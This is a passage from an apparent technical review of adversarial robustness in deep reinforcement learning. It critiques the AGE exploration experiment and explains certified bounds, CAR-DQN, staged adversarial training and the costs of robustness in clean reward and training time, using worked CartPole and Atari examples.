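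These figures come from the adversary's training, and there is no separate final test. The published reward also does not enforce the five-action limit. Each forced action reduces the adversary's reward by 1 up to the fifth, and by 5 after that. An adversary that forced seven actions and ended the episode after eight steps would receive 492 − (5 + 2 × 5) = 477. Staying within the budget against the A2C agent would earn it only 224 − 5 = 219, so a well-trained adversary should exceed the budget. Behzadan and Hsu describe the A2C figure as the "best 5-action indication of convergence", which suggests that they took it from a stage of training when the adversary was using about five actions. If so, part of the difference between agents may reflect how much each adversary had learned by then.

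The adversary's input doesn't include the number of actions it has already forced, so it can't plan how to use its budget. A better version would add this number to the input and remove the option of forcing an action once the budget is used up.

The comparison also doesn't show that DQNs in general are less robust. The DQN trained for 100,000 steps, the A2C agent for 500,000 and the PPO2 agent for a million. The DQN may simply have had less practice at balancing a pole from unusual positions.

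### The results for AGE

Behzadan and Hsu trained a CartPole agent with AGE, which draws low-valued actions more often when it explores, and compared it with an agent that used ε-greedy exploration. They report four results:

- Training with AGE converged and was noticeably more stable than training with ε-greedy.
- After the same amount of training, the adversary caused less regret against the AGE agent.
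- The adversary also needed more forced actions against the AGE agent.
- The adversary had not converged after 100,000 steps against the AGE agent, but converged after about 90,000 against the ε-greedy agent.

They present these results as curves and give no final values for regret or forced actions. The scales of the two adversary figures still contain some information:

| | ε-greedy agent | AGE agent |
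|---|---|---|
| Regret axis, lowest and highest marks | 380 and 480 | 450 and 490 |
| Forced-action axis, lowest and highest marks | 10 and 50 | 7.5 and 25 |
| Training steps, highest mark | 160,000 | 100,000 |

Plotting programs usually fit each axis to the data, so the axis marks give a rough estimate of the regret. If this axis was fitted that way, the regret against the AGE agent reached about 490, which means the agent lasted only around ten steps. AGE did not prevent an almost total loss of reward. The unlimited adversary can defeat any agent about that quickly, so the test left little room for AGE to show an improvement.

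The scales also suggest that the AGE agent may have done worse early in the adversary's training. A regret of 380 corresponds to an episode of 120 steps, and a regret of 450 to one of 50 steps. The highest marks for forced actions, 50 and 25, are about 42% and 50% of those lengths, which is roughly what an untrained adversary would produce by forcing actions at random. On this reading, the ε-greedy agent at first survived more than twice as long as the AGE agent. AGE could still have had the reported advantage later in training, when the adversary was more skilful, but by then both agents would have been losing nearly all their reward.

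The difference in convergence is weak evidence too. Training a DQN adversary involves random starting weights, exploration and batches, any of which could delay convergence by 10,000 steps. And an adversary that takes longer to learn may end up just as effective. The scale for the ε-greedy figure extends to 160,000 steps, so Behzadan and Hsu seem to have followed that adversary for many more steps than the other one.

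In the plot of the AGE agent's training, the axis for average reward over 100 episodes is marked only up to 400, although a perfect agent would average 500. The agent may therefore have converged to imperfect play. An ε-greedy curve on the same scale would help, but the figure shows only AGE.

### What the AGE experiment leaves out

Several pieces of evidence are missing:

- **Repeated runs.** Behzadan and Hsu give no random seeds, number of training runs or error bars, so chance could explain the differences.
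- **A final test.** For the DQN, A2C and PPO2 agents, they let the trained adversary play further episodes and published the averages. They give no such averages for the AGE agent.
- **Noise in the weights.** Their summary promises a comparison with this form of exploration, but the results compare AGE only with ε-greedy.
- **Ordinary adversarial training.** The benchmark results don't include an agent that trained on perturbed observations, so they can't support the claim that AGE needs fewer of them.
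- **Observation attacks.** The adversary forces actions directly, so the experiment can't show whether AGE makes an agent harder to fool.

The claim that AGE saves training steps rests on a comparison between two different tasks. Behzadan and Hsu compare an AGE agent that learned CartPole from scratch with a fully trained agent recovering from attacks at p = 0.2 or 0.4. The second agent only had to adapt to false observations, but its replay buffer filled slowly with new experience. There's no reason to expect the two tasks to take the same number of steps, with or without AGE.

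The end points also differ. Both curves measure reward during training, but the claim is about the number of steps needed to reach a given level of robustness. A fair comparison would count every training step, including the ordinary training before adversarial training, until each agent reached the same target score against the same attack.

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the AGE experiment. The evidence for its effect on resilience therefore comes from one set of curves on one task.

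### Training the agents for a fair test

A fair test would give every agent the same network, replay settings and number of training steps. It should compare AGE alone, ε-greedy at the usual exploration rate and at twice that rate, ordinary adversarial training, and AGE combined with perturbed observations. It should also use a task with more than two actions, such as Lunar Lander, which has four.

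The agents should have similar clean rewards before the attacks begin, because a worse agent can have lower regret. Suppose one agent scores 500 without interference and 100 under attack, while another scores 300 and 50. The second agent has lower regret (250 instead of 400) but does worse in both conditions. Reporting clean and attacked rewards alongside regret avoids this problem.

Each method also needs several training runs. If scores under attack have a standard deviation of 50 between runs, the difference between two methods has a standard error of about 41 with three runs each and about 16 with twenty. An improvement of 40 would be unconvincing with three runs each but fairly convincing with twenty.

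Worst-case results can vary much more between training seeds than averages do. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) gives an example in which several PPO agents find their way across a grid. Over three training seeds, the average success rate under attack was 94.6%, 95.1% and 94.6%, while the success rate under the most damaging attack setting was 72.5%, 75.8% and 84.2%. A single run would have given a good estimate of the average but not of the worst case.

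*RoAd-RL* (2026) introduces a library that can automate much of the repetition by running combinations of attacks and defences over a range of perturbation sizes and seeds. One of its examples tests a DQN on Lunar Lander with no perturbation and with three perturbation sizes, using three seeds. The library calculates each episode's seed from the experiment's seed and the episode number, so different agents can face the same starting conditions. This makes the test episodes reproducible, but it doesn't replace training each agent several times.

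### Attacks the agent has not practised against

An agent trained on one attack may learn to resist only that attack. If training used FGSM perturbations at a single size, the test should also use stronger methods and other sizes. Schott and colleagues tested agents over a range of attack strengths and found that training at one fixed strength, or at strengths drawn uniformly at random, either made the agent overfit or lowered its performance. Testing only at the training strength could miss the overfitting.

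Robustness sometimes carries over to attacks stronger than those used in training. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) trained agents against an adversary with a budget of 1 and tested them against adversaries with budgets of 3 and 5. The training seemed to help against these too. However, the attacks altered rewards instead of observations, and the agents were not DQNs, so the result is more useful as an example of how to run such a test than as a guide to how AGE would perform.

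Gradient attacks such as PGD can also fail because of a poor starting point. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* runs PGD from five random starting points and keeps the agents' lowest success rate. The extra starts add little computation and make it less likely that an agent looks robust only because the search for a perturbation was too weak.

The test should also include adversaries that learn to plan over many steps. Three are common in recent work. Robust SARSA trains a Q-network to estimate the value of the agent's actions and uses it to find harmful perturbations, while SA-RL and PA-AD train a policy that generates them. The effectiveness of all three depends heavily on their training settings, so a poorly tuned adversary can make a vulnerable agent look robust.

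*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) identified the 5% of settings that produced the strongest attacks on each defence and found little overlap between these groups. The best settings against one agent may therefore be poor against another, so one good set isn't enough. For this reason, the paper tested each agent against 1,296 PA-AD attackers, 600 SA-RL attackers and 432 Robust SARSA attackers.

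With so many attackers, the single lowest score may be unrepresentative. The same work therefore uses conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of a chosen percentage of the scores, counted from the lowest. If 80 attackers face an agent and the four lowest scores are 100, 140, 180 and 220, the worst case is 100 and the CVaR at 5% is 160. A larger percentage gives more weight to ordinary attacks.

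*A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also trains separate attackers for each agent. It evaluates each attack over 1,000 episodes (50 for each of 20 seeds) and reports the lowest result from the three kinds of attacker. However, it chooses which trained agent to report partly by performance under attack. The highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high, so an agent chosen this way should face newly trained attackers before anyone reports its score.

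The most informative test of AGE would combine learned observation attacks with a corrected version of Behzadan and Hsu's benchmark. The corrected benchmark would let the adversary force one, two, three, five or ten actions per episode, and the adversary would know how many it had left. If agents learn to recover through AGE, its advantage should appear when the adversary can force a few actions and shrink as the adversary takes control of most steps. The observation attacks would show whether AGE also makes false readings less likely to change the agent's action.

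### Guaranteed bounds on the value of each action

An agent that withstands every attack in a test might still fail against an untested one. Certified bounds also cover untested attacks. *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2019) uses them in CARRL, the method mentioned earlier that picks the action with the highest guaranteed Q-value.

CARRL assumes the true state could be anywhere within b of the observation and calculates a lower bound on each action's Q-value over that region.

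The calculation would be simple if the network were a weighted sum, but its hidden units usually output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A unit whose input stays positive throughout the region outputs that input unchanged, and one whose input stays negative always outputs 0. The input to each remaining unit could be positive or negative within the region, so CARRL draws one straight line above the unit's possible outputs and another below them.

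Suppose a unit's input z can lie anywhere between −1 and 3. The two lines are 0.75(z + 1) and 0.75z:

| Input z | Lower line | True output | Upper line |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 3 | 3 |

The true output always lies between the lines. The program replaces each uncertain unit with the appropriate line, so it can carry a weighted sum of the original inputs through the whole network. This keeps information that separate ranges lose. In the earlier example of a network that subtracts one copy of an input from another, the two weights cancel and the program correctly finds that the result is always 0.

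Suppose the lower bound for one action comes out as

10 + x₁ + 2x₂ + 6x₃ + 3x₄,

and the agent observes (0.02, −0.10, 0.03, 0.12). The expression equals 10.36 at that observation. If every input could be wrong by 0.05, the lowest value in the region is 10.36 − 0.05 × 12 = 9.76. If only the pole's angle and the speed of its tip could be wrong, it is 10.36 − 0.05 × 9 = 9.91. Lütjens and colleagues allow a separate limit for each input, which suits tasks where one sensor is more reliable than another or uses different units.

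On a version of CartPole with a maximum score of 200, random noise of up to 0.25 lowered an ordinary DQN's score from 199 to 141. With CARRL, the score under the same noise was 180. But CARRL assumed errors of at most 0.05, so much of the noise fell outside the region its bounds covered. The bounds therefore don't guarantee the higher score, though it is experimental evidence that caution helped.

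CARRL's guarantee also applies to the network's estimated Q-values, which may be wrong, although Lütjens and colleagues assume that training has produced the true ones. In a second task, an agent had to reach a goal without colliding with a moving obstacle. Assuming some error in the observations reduced collisions, but when the assumed error exceeded about 0.1, the agent ran away from the obstacle and never reached its goal. Lütjens and colleagues think that the larger range of possible states included some far from the training data, where the network's estimates were inaccurate.

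### Guaranteed bounds on a whole episode

A bound on reward is more useful for comparing agents than a bound on estimated values. Li and colleagues calculate the guaranteed minimum mentioned earlier in four steps:

1. The agent plays many episodes without an adversary. Before each action, it adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to its observation.
2. The program calculates how far a perturbation could shift the probabilities of the noisy observations.
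3. It finds the lowest average result consistent with a shift of that size.
4. It subtracts a margin for chance, so that the bound holds with 99% confidence.

In one version of the second step, the largest change in the probability of any event is

2Φ(L/2σ) − 1,

where L is the size of the perturbation and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

Suppose a CartPole agent still scores 500 in every episode with noise of σ = 0.2, the level that Li and colleagues used. For a perturbation of overall length 0.1, the formula gives 0.197, so in the worst case the adversary could reduce the score to 0 in 19.7% of episodes. The average would still be at least 401. At a length of 0.4, the formula gives 0.683 and the guaranteed average falls to 159.

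The margin for chance lowers these figures further. For scores between 0 and 500, the standard formula that Li and colleagues use gives a margin of about 26 with 1,000 episodes and about 8 with 10,000. They apply it to the reward after transforming it to account for risk, so their margins are on a different scale.

The budget L covers the whole episode. A length of 0.1 allows the adversary to shift all four CartPole inputs by 0.05 once, or by only 0.005 at each of 100 observations. An adversary that shifted every input by 0.05 on all 500 steps would need a length of about 2.2, and the guaranteed average would be practically zero. This kind of bound therefore provides little information about how the agent would perform against an adversary that attacks at full strength throughout a long episode.

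Li and colleagues' derivation also assumes that the adversary perturbs only the first observation. They argue that the effects carry through the rest of the episode. They describe an earlier proof by Kumar and colleagues that, for one common way of measuring perturbations, an adversary can do as much damage by using its whole budget at the start as by spreading it out. Users should check whether the same argument applies to other measures.

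CROP, another method that Li and colleagues review, can certify single actions as well as total reward. It averages Q-values over noisy observations and uses the gap between the two highest averages to calculate how large a perturbation must be before it can change the action. To certify total reward, one version searches the action sequences an adversary could cause. This can give a tighter bound, but the number of sequences grows quickly when many actions lack certificates.

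An attack gives an upper limit on an agent's worst-case reward, and a certified bound gives a lower limit. If the strongest attack tried reduces a noisy agent's average score to 430 and the bound for the same budget is 401, the true worst case lies between them, apart from sampling error. Comparing AGE with ε-greedy this way requires the same noise and budget for both agents. If the AGE agent's guaranteed score were higher than the ε-greedy agent's score under attack, AGE would have the better worst case at that budget, even against untried attacks.

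## What robustness costs in clean reward and training time

An agent with a better worst case may still be the wrong choice if it plays worse when nobody interferes or takes a month to train. Robust training can lower clean reward, require more environment steps (the moves an agent makes while it learns) and add computation to each step. Methods often reduce one of these burdens by increasing another. For example, SA-DQN's penalty needs no attacked episodes, but calculating it slows down every update.

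### Where the costs come from

Clean reward can fall because a robustness penalty pulls the Q-values away from the rewards they should predict, or because attacked transitions displace ordinary ones in the replay buffer. It can also fall because the agent is justifiably cautious. In the earlier example with two routes, a cautious agent gives up a reward of 2 in every clean episode to avoid a possible disaster, which is worthwhile only if the disaster is likely enough.

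An agent needs extra steps because it has to meet altered observations or unusual states often enough to learn from them. Studies differ in which steps they count. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, started from an Atari agent with 6 million steps of ordinary training and added 4.5 million steps of robust training, an increase of 75%. Leaving out the first phase would make the method look much cheaper. (Uneven counting is also a problem with the claim that AGE saves training steps.)

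The extra computation comes mostly from searching for adversarial observations. Each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, so a ten-step attack on an observation adds ten forward and ten backward passes. An agent without an adversary needs one forward pass to choose its action. Methods based on bounds avoid this search but must compute a range of values at every layer.

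Li and colleagues trained four defences for 4.5 million frames on identical hardware. RADIAL took about 12 hours, their own method, CAR-DQN, took 14, WocaR took 20 and SA-DQN took 27. They give no time for ordinary training, so these figures don't show how much training time a defence adds. In their 2025 survey, Wu and colleagues still list lower computational complexity as one of the field's research needs.

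### Too strong an attack, too early

Schott and colleagues point out that an agent under a very strong attack may be unable to solve the task, and then has no reward to learn from. It may also get stuck in a poor part of the task.

The reward can disappear abruptly. Suppose an agent earns a reward only after 20 correct moves in a row, and one forced action ends the attempt. If each move is attacked with probability p and every attack succeeds, an agent that makes no mistakes of its own reaches the reward with probability (1 − p)²⁰. The table shows this probability and the average number of rewards in a buffer of 50,000 transitions.

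| p | Attempts that succeed | Rewards in the buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2,500 |
| 0.1 | 12% | about 690 |
| 0.2 | 1.2% | about 120 |
| 0.5 | 0.0001% | about 0.02 |

At p = 0.5, the agent would receive about one reward for every 40 times it refilled its buffer. Without rewards, every target is 0.99 times the highest Q-value estimate for the next state, so the Q-values and the gaps between actions shrink towards zero. An untrained agent would do even worse, because its own mistakes add to those the adversary causes. A trained agent starts with useful estimates but can lose them in the same way if the attack continues long enough.

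### Does clean reward have to fall?

The argument that robustness and clean reward unavoidably conflict comes from Zhang and colleagues' ring of three states, where the best clean policy earns no reward under attack. Of the policies compared earlier, the best defence from state 1 was to choose at random, which halves the clean reward. SA-DQN with bounds also lost some clean reward on Freeway.

Li and colleagues reply that such conflicts are rare. They assume that every observation within b of a true state has the same best action as that state, according to the true Q-values. Given this assumption, they prove that the best policy without an attack is also the best policy under the strongest attack.

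An agent with the true Q-values takes the best action for whatever it observes. By assumption, that action is also best for the true state, so the adversary can't make the agent choose badly. The agent therefore earns its full clean reward under attack, and no policy could earn more.

Nearly everything here depends on the assumption, so the dispute is about how often it holds. It fails in the ring, where the adversary can make any state look like any other, but it is plausible on Atari at b = 1/255. A perturbed frame is usually a picture that the game never produces, so the question is whether two genuine screens with different best actions could lead to the same perturbed frame. That would require every pixel in the two screens to match to within two steps of brightness, and a ball that moves by one pixel usually changes some pixels by far more.

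CartPole is less favourable, because its states vary continuously and the best push has to switch from left to right somewhere. Suppose the example network with weights of 1, 2, 6 and 3 gave the true preference. At b = 0.05, an adversary can shift that preference by 0.6, so the assumption fails wherever the preference is weaker than 0.6, including at the example observation, where the preference is 0.36.

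Li and colleagues estimate the share of such states at around bᵈ, where d is the number of inputs. For CartPole at b = 0.05, this would be about six in a million. The estimate is too low for a task like CartPole, because ties between two actions form a surface in the state space, and the share of states near a surface is proportional to b. Mistakes near a tie lose little reward, though, because both actions have nearly the same value there.

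### Why a low average error is not enough

Ordinary DQNs are easy to fool even if the best clean policy is also robust. Li and colleagues attribute this to how training measures error. An ordinary DQN reduces its average TD error, which can leave large errors in small regions.

Suppose a state is a single number between 0 and 1, and the network ranks the actions correctly except in ten bands, each 0.001 wide, centered at 0.05, 0.15, and so on up to 0.95. The agent chooses badly in only 1% of states, so its clean reward barely falls. But every state is within 0.05 of a band, so an adversary that can shift the reading by up to b = 0.05 can always make the agent choose badly. These bands could not exist if every Q-value error were smaller than half the gap between the Q-values of the best and second-best actions.

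Li and colleagues construct a task in which the average error in the Q-values can be arbitrarily small while every state remains vulnerable to attack. In the same task, if the largest error is small enough, only states near a change in the best action are vulnerable. The example proves that a low average error doesn't guarantee robustness, but not that it always produces a fragile agent.

By a standard result, the largest error in the Q-values is at most the largest expected TD error divided by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, the expected TD error would have to stay below 0.001 in every state to keep all the Q-values within 0.1 of the truth. Nobody can check this for every Atari screen, so CAR-DQN uses a substitute. For each transition in a batch, the program looks for the observation s̃ within b of s that gives the largest error:

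e = max |r + γ max Q(s',a') − Q(s̃,a)|.

It then weights each transition in proportion to exp(e/λ), where λ controls how much more the large errors count.

In the pole example, pushing right from the true state had a target of 10.90, and the network estimated 10.36 at s and 9.88 at s̃, so the ordinary TD error is 0.54. If s̃ is the worst observation within b, CAR-DQN trains on an error of 1.02, the same error as when the agent acted on s but stored s̃. If a second transition in the batch has a worst error of 0.10, the two transitions get weights of about 0.72 and 0.28 at λ = 1.

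SA-DQN's penalty forces apart the Q-values of equally good actions. This loss has no such term, so it conflicts less with accurate Q-values. However, it only trains the Q-value of the action the agent took, so an action the agent rarely tries could still get a high Q-value when the observation is false.

### The scores of CAR-DQN

All the robust agents in the table started from the same agent and trained for 4.5 million extra steps. The attack was a ten-step PGD at b = 1/255.

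| Agent | BankHeist, clean | BankHeist, attacked | RoadRunner, clean | RoadRunner, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 1,317 | 22 | 41,492 | 0 |
| SA-DQN with PGD | 1,249 | 966 | 33,380 | 20,482 |
| CAR-DQN with PGD | 1,307 | 1,243 | 49,700 | 43,286 |
| SA-DQN with bounds | 1,236 | 1,232 | 46,372 | 44,960 |
| CAR-DQN with bounds | 1,350 | 1,348 | 49,500 | 48,230 |

(The RoadRunner scores in the last row come from a separate comparison in the same work.)

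CAR-DQN with bounds earned higher clean reward than the ordinary DQN in both games, though its extra training steps may account for the difference. RADIAL did about as well on BankHeist, scoring 1,342 both with and without an attack, so CAR-DQN's particular loss function isn't required to maintain clean reward. These results suggest that robustness need not lower clean reward on these games, at least for perturbations of one brightness step.

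A further comparison on RoadRunner tests the theory behind the method:

| Training loss | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average, true observations | 43,795 | 0 |
| Worst observations, all transitions weighted equally | 40,890 | 36,760 |
| Worst observations, larger errors weighted more (λ = 1) | 49,500 | 48,230 |
| Worst observations, only the largest error in each batch | 25,160 | 24,540 |

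Averaging the error over the batch raised the attacked score from 0 to 36,760, as long as the network trained on the worst version of each observation. Weighting larger errors more heavily improved both the clean and attacked scores. Training on only the largest error was closest to the theory but did worst of the three, because it discarded most of each batch. Li and colleagues nevertheless present the results as support for minimising the largest error instead of the average. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) extends the theoretical analysis to methods that learn a policy directly.

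### Raising the attack in stages

Larger perturbations are harder to learn from, so Junlin Wu and Yevgeniy Vorobeychik (2022) increase b in stages in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum*. The procedure is:

1. Start with an agent that already withstands small perturbations. For most of the experiments this was a RADIAL agent, robust up to b = 3/255.
2. Increase b by 1/255 and train several copies of the agent, each for 4.5 million frames.
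3. Score each copy by its clean reward plus its average reward under attack at the current and previous sizes, and keep the best copy.
4. Optionally, test that copy against larger perturbations and skip ahead to the first size that defeats it.

Training several copies reduces the risk that one bad run spoils every later stage. To save computation, Wu and Vorobeychik used a single FGSM step from a random starting point and stored the perturbation in the replay buffer for reuse in later batches. They limited the buffer to 50,000 transitions because stored perturbations become outdated as the network changes.

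The table shows the results on BankHeist. Each attacked score is the lowest from four kinds of attack.

| Training | Clean | b = 5/255 | b = 10/255 | b = 15/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 1,326 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One run of adversarial training | 1,271 | 129 | 6 | 0 |
| Stages, one run at each size | 1,311 | 245 | 1 | 0 |
| Stages, best of several runs | 1,286 | 1,144 | 989 | 251 |
| Stages, best of several runs, with skipping | 1,308 | 1,096 | 664 | 587 |
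| RADIAL in stages, then adversarial training | 1,215 | 1,093 | 1,011 | 962 |

Increasing b gradually helped little by itself, since the agent with one run at each value of b did little better than the agent with a single run. Keeping the best of several copies seems to have produced the improvement, but that agent also had 60 training runs instead of 15 and started from a RADIAL agent instead of an ordinary DQN. Either advantage could explain part of it.

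Results also varied considerably when Wu and Vorobeychik repeated the whole procedure. At b = 15/255, the three repeats scored 249, 720 and 251 without skipping, and 587, 471 and 113 with skipping. The strongest method in the table had only one repeat.

That method's clean score was 8% below the ordinary DQN's. On RoadRunner, the same combination scored 42,490 without an attack, 2% below the ordinary agent, and 25,325 at b = 15/255. On Pong, the best agents played almost perfectly at up to 25/255. Making an agent robust to large perturbations can therefore reduce its clean reward by an amount that depends on the game, and this reduction doesn't appear in the tests at 1/255.

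Training took much longer. One run took about 12 hours on a single graphics card. Without skipping, Pong needed 66 runs, or 33 days and 297 million frames. With skipping, it needed 19.3 runs on average, or just under 10 days. Wu and Vorobeychik conclude that skipping cut training time by more than half in every game. Their run counts show savings that large on Pong and Freeway, but only about 44% on RoadRunner and 30% on BankHeist. Copies in the same stage can train in parallel, which shortens the wait without reducing the total computation.

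### Keeping reward within reach

A fixed schedule applies the same perturbation size in every state, although some states leave far less room for error than others. Schott and colleagues give the example of a narrow bridge, where a badly distorted observation may make crossing impossible, even though an agent could recover from the same distortion on open ground. If the agent has to cross the bridge, it can learn how only if the attack there is weak enough.

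They therefore limit the attack according to how much reward remains attainable. For a state and action, let Q₀ be the most an agent could earn without an attack, and let Q₁ be the most it could earn against the strongest allowed attack. An attack is α-reward-preserving if an agent that had fully adapted to it could still earn at least

Q₁ + α(Q₀ − Q₁).

If Q₀ is 100, Q₁ is 20 and α is 0.6, the attack must leave a reward of at least 20 + 0.6 × 80 = 68 attainable. At α = 1 the full clean reward must remain attainable, and at α = 0 the adversary may use the strongest attack.

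The choice of α also affects how cautious the agent becomes. Apart from a correction term, the agent prefers the safer of two actions if the reward it gains under the strongest attack exceeds α/(1 − α) times the clean reward it gives up. In the route example, the safe route earns 2 less clean reward but 58 more in the worst case. At α = 0.6, the gain only has to exceed 1.5 × 2 = 3, so the agent takes the safe route. It would take the risky route only if α were above 29/30, the same break-even point as a weight of 1/30 on the worst action.

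Q₀ and Q₁ are unknown in practice, so Schott and colleagues estimate them with extra networks that take the perturbation size as an input. The estimates describe a copy of the agent that lags slightly behind the current one. At each step, the program checks 40 sizes, finds the largest that should preserve enough reward, and draws a random size that usually falls below it.

The experiments used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and an agent trained by soft actor-critic rather than a DQN. After 30 million steps of further training, agents with α between 0.3 and 0.7 performed well across the whole range of perturbation sizes, and α = 0.6 did best. That agent also got more reward than agents trained with a constant or uniformly random perturbation size, both with and without an attack. The results are reported as curves from three training seeds on this one task.

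A DQN version should be possible, since the definition uses Q-values and the adversary only has to choose a size. It would require training the extra networks, and its estimates would be least reliable early in training, when too strong an attack does the most harm.

### Other changes to the picture

Clean reward and reward under a small perturbation don't measure how an agent handles every kind of change to its observations. In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, Korkmaz (2023) tested agents on changes that require no knowledge of the network, such as shifting, rotating, blurring or brightening the screen. Korkmaz measured the impact of each change on a scale where 0 means the score was unaffected and 1 means the agent got the game's lowest score.

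Ordinary agents were already fragile. On BankHeist, rotating the screen by 1.4 degrees had an impact of 0.997 and shifting it by one pixel in each direction had an impact of 0.985, compared with 0.982 for an attack designed for the specific network.

Korkmaz then applied the same changes to agents trained with SA-DQN (in its Double DQN form) and RADIAL. These are the impacts on BankHeist, averaged over ten runs:

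| Change | SA-DQN | RADIAL | Ordinary DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.881 | 0.959 | 0.971 |
| Compression artefacts | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.984 |
| Blur | 0.003 | 0.985 | 0.983 |
| Rotation | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 |

The table doesn't show that robust training made agents worse, and SA-DQN clearly helped against blur. But most of these changes ruined every agent's performance, so differences between agents would be hard to see. Stronger evidence of harm from robust training comes from varying the size of each change. When Korkmaz raised the brightness setting by 3.1 to 20, apparently on the usual scale of 255, the robustly trained agents' performance collapsed almost completely, while the ordinary agent's barely dropped.

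Korkmaz explains this by noting that adversarial perturbations mostly add fine detail, whereas a change in brightness affects the whole picture evenly, and training against one may increase sensitivity to the other. A weighted sum of four inputs shows how this could happen. With weights of 3, −3, 3 and −3, an FGSM attack at b = 0.05 shifts the sum by 0.6, but brightening every input equally has no effect. With weights of 2, 2, 2 and 2, the same attack shifts the sum by only 0.4, but brightening every input by 0.1 shifts it by 0.8. Training that reduces sensitivity to the attack could move a network from the first set of weights to the second.

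The certificates for SA-DQN cover changes of at most one brightness step. These results show that an agent can lose robustness outside that limit, which doesn't contradict the certificates. Li and colleagues cite Korkmaz's finding that robust agents remain vulnerable to such changes, but their tests use only gradient-based attacks at b = 1/255, so the scores don't show whether CAR-DQN is vulnerable too. An agent that withstood every perturbation of 20/255 would also withstand a uniform change in brightness of that size. Rotations and shifts can change individual pixels by much more, so they need separate tests.

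### Choosing a starting point and monitoring training

Robust training should usually start from a trained agent, for the same reason that the learned adversary in the driving experiments had to start late. Wu and Vorobeychik also found that agents with a high clean reward were more stable in later stages.

A trained agent may explore too little to change its route. If it takes route A on 99% of its visits, it gathers few transitions from the safer route B, so temporarily increasing ε may help. Further training can also damage what the agent has already learned. In one RoadRunner experiment, Wu and Vorobeychik had to reduce the learning rate to a thousandth of its usual value to stop the clean reward from falling sharply.

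A training log should include:

- clean reward, from separate episodes without attacks or exploration
- reward under attack at the current and previous perturbation sizes
- the share of perturbations that change the agent's action
- the share of transitions in the buffer that contain a reward, if rewards are rare
- the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values in a fixed set of states
- all environment steps and computing time, including ordinary training and discarded runs.

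Agents attacked at low p also got worse before they recovered, so a drop in reward just after an attack begins is not a reason to stop. A simultaneous fall in clean and attacked reward is more worrying. Wu and Vorobeychik saw this when agents began to collapse. In their RADIAL experiments, they repeated a stage if clean reward fell below a threshold, and stopped after two consecutive stages below it. Other signs that the adversary is too strong are rewards disappearing from the buffer, shrinking gaps between Q-values, and no recovery after the buffer has refilled several times. The remedy is to return to the last good copy of the agent and reduce b or p.

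An attack can also become too weak without anyone noticing. One of the RoadRunner agents scored 41,045 both without an attack and under a 30-step PGD attack at b = 15/255, but only 6,350 when the adversary tried FGSM from 1,000 random starting points. Wu and Vorobeychik attribute such results to gradients that no longer lead the attack to harmful perturbations. In a related experiment with PPO, they found that continuing to train on ineffective perturbations made the agent less robust. It is therefore worth testing the agent with a second kind of attack before increasing b.
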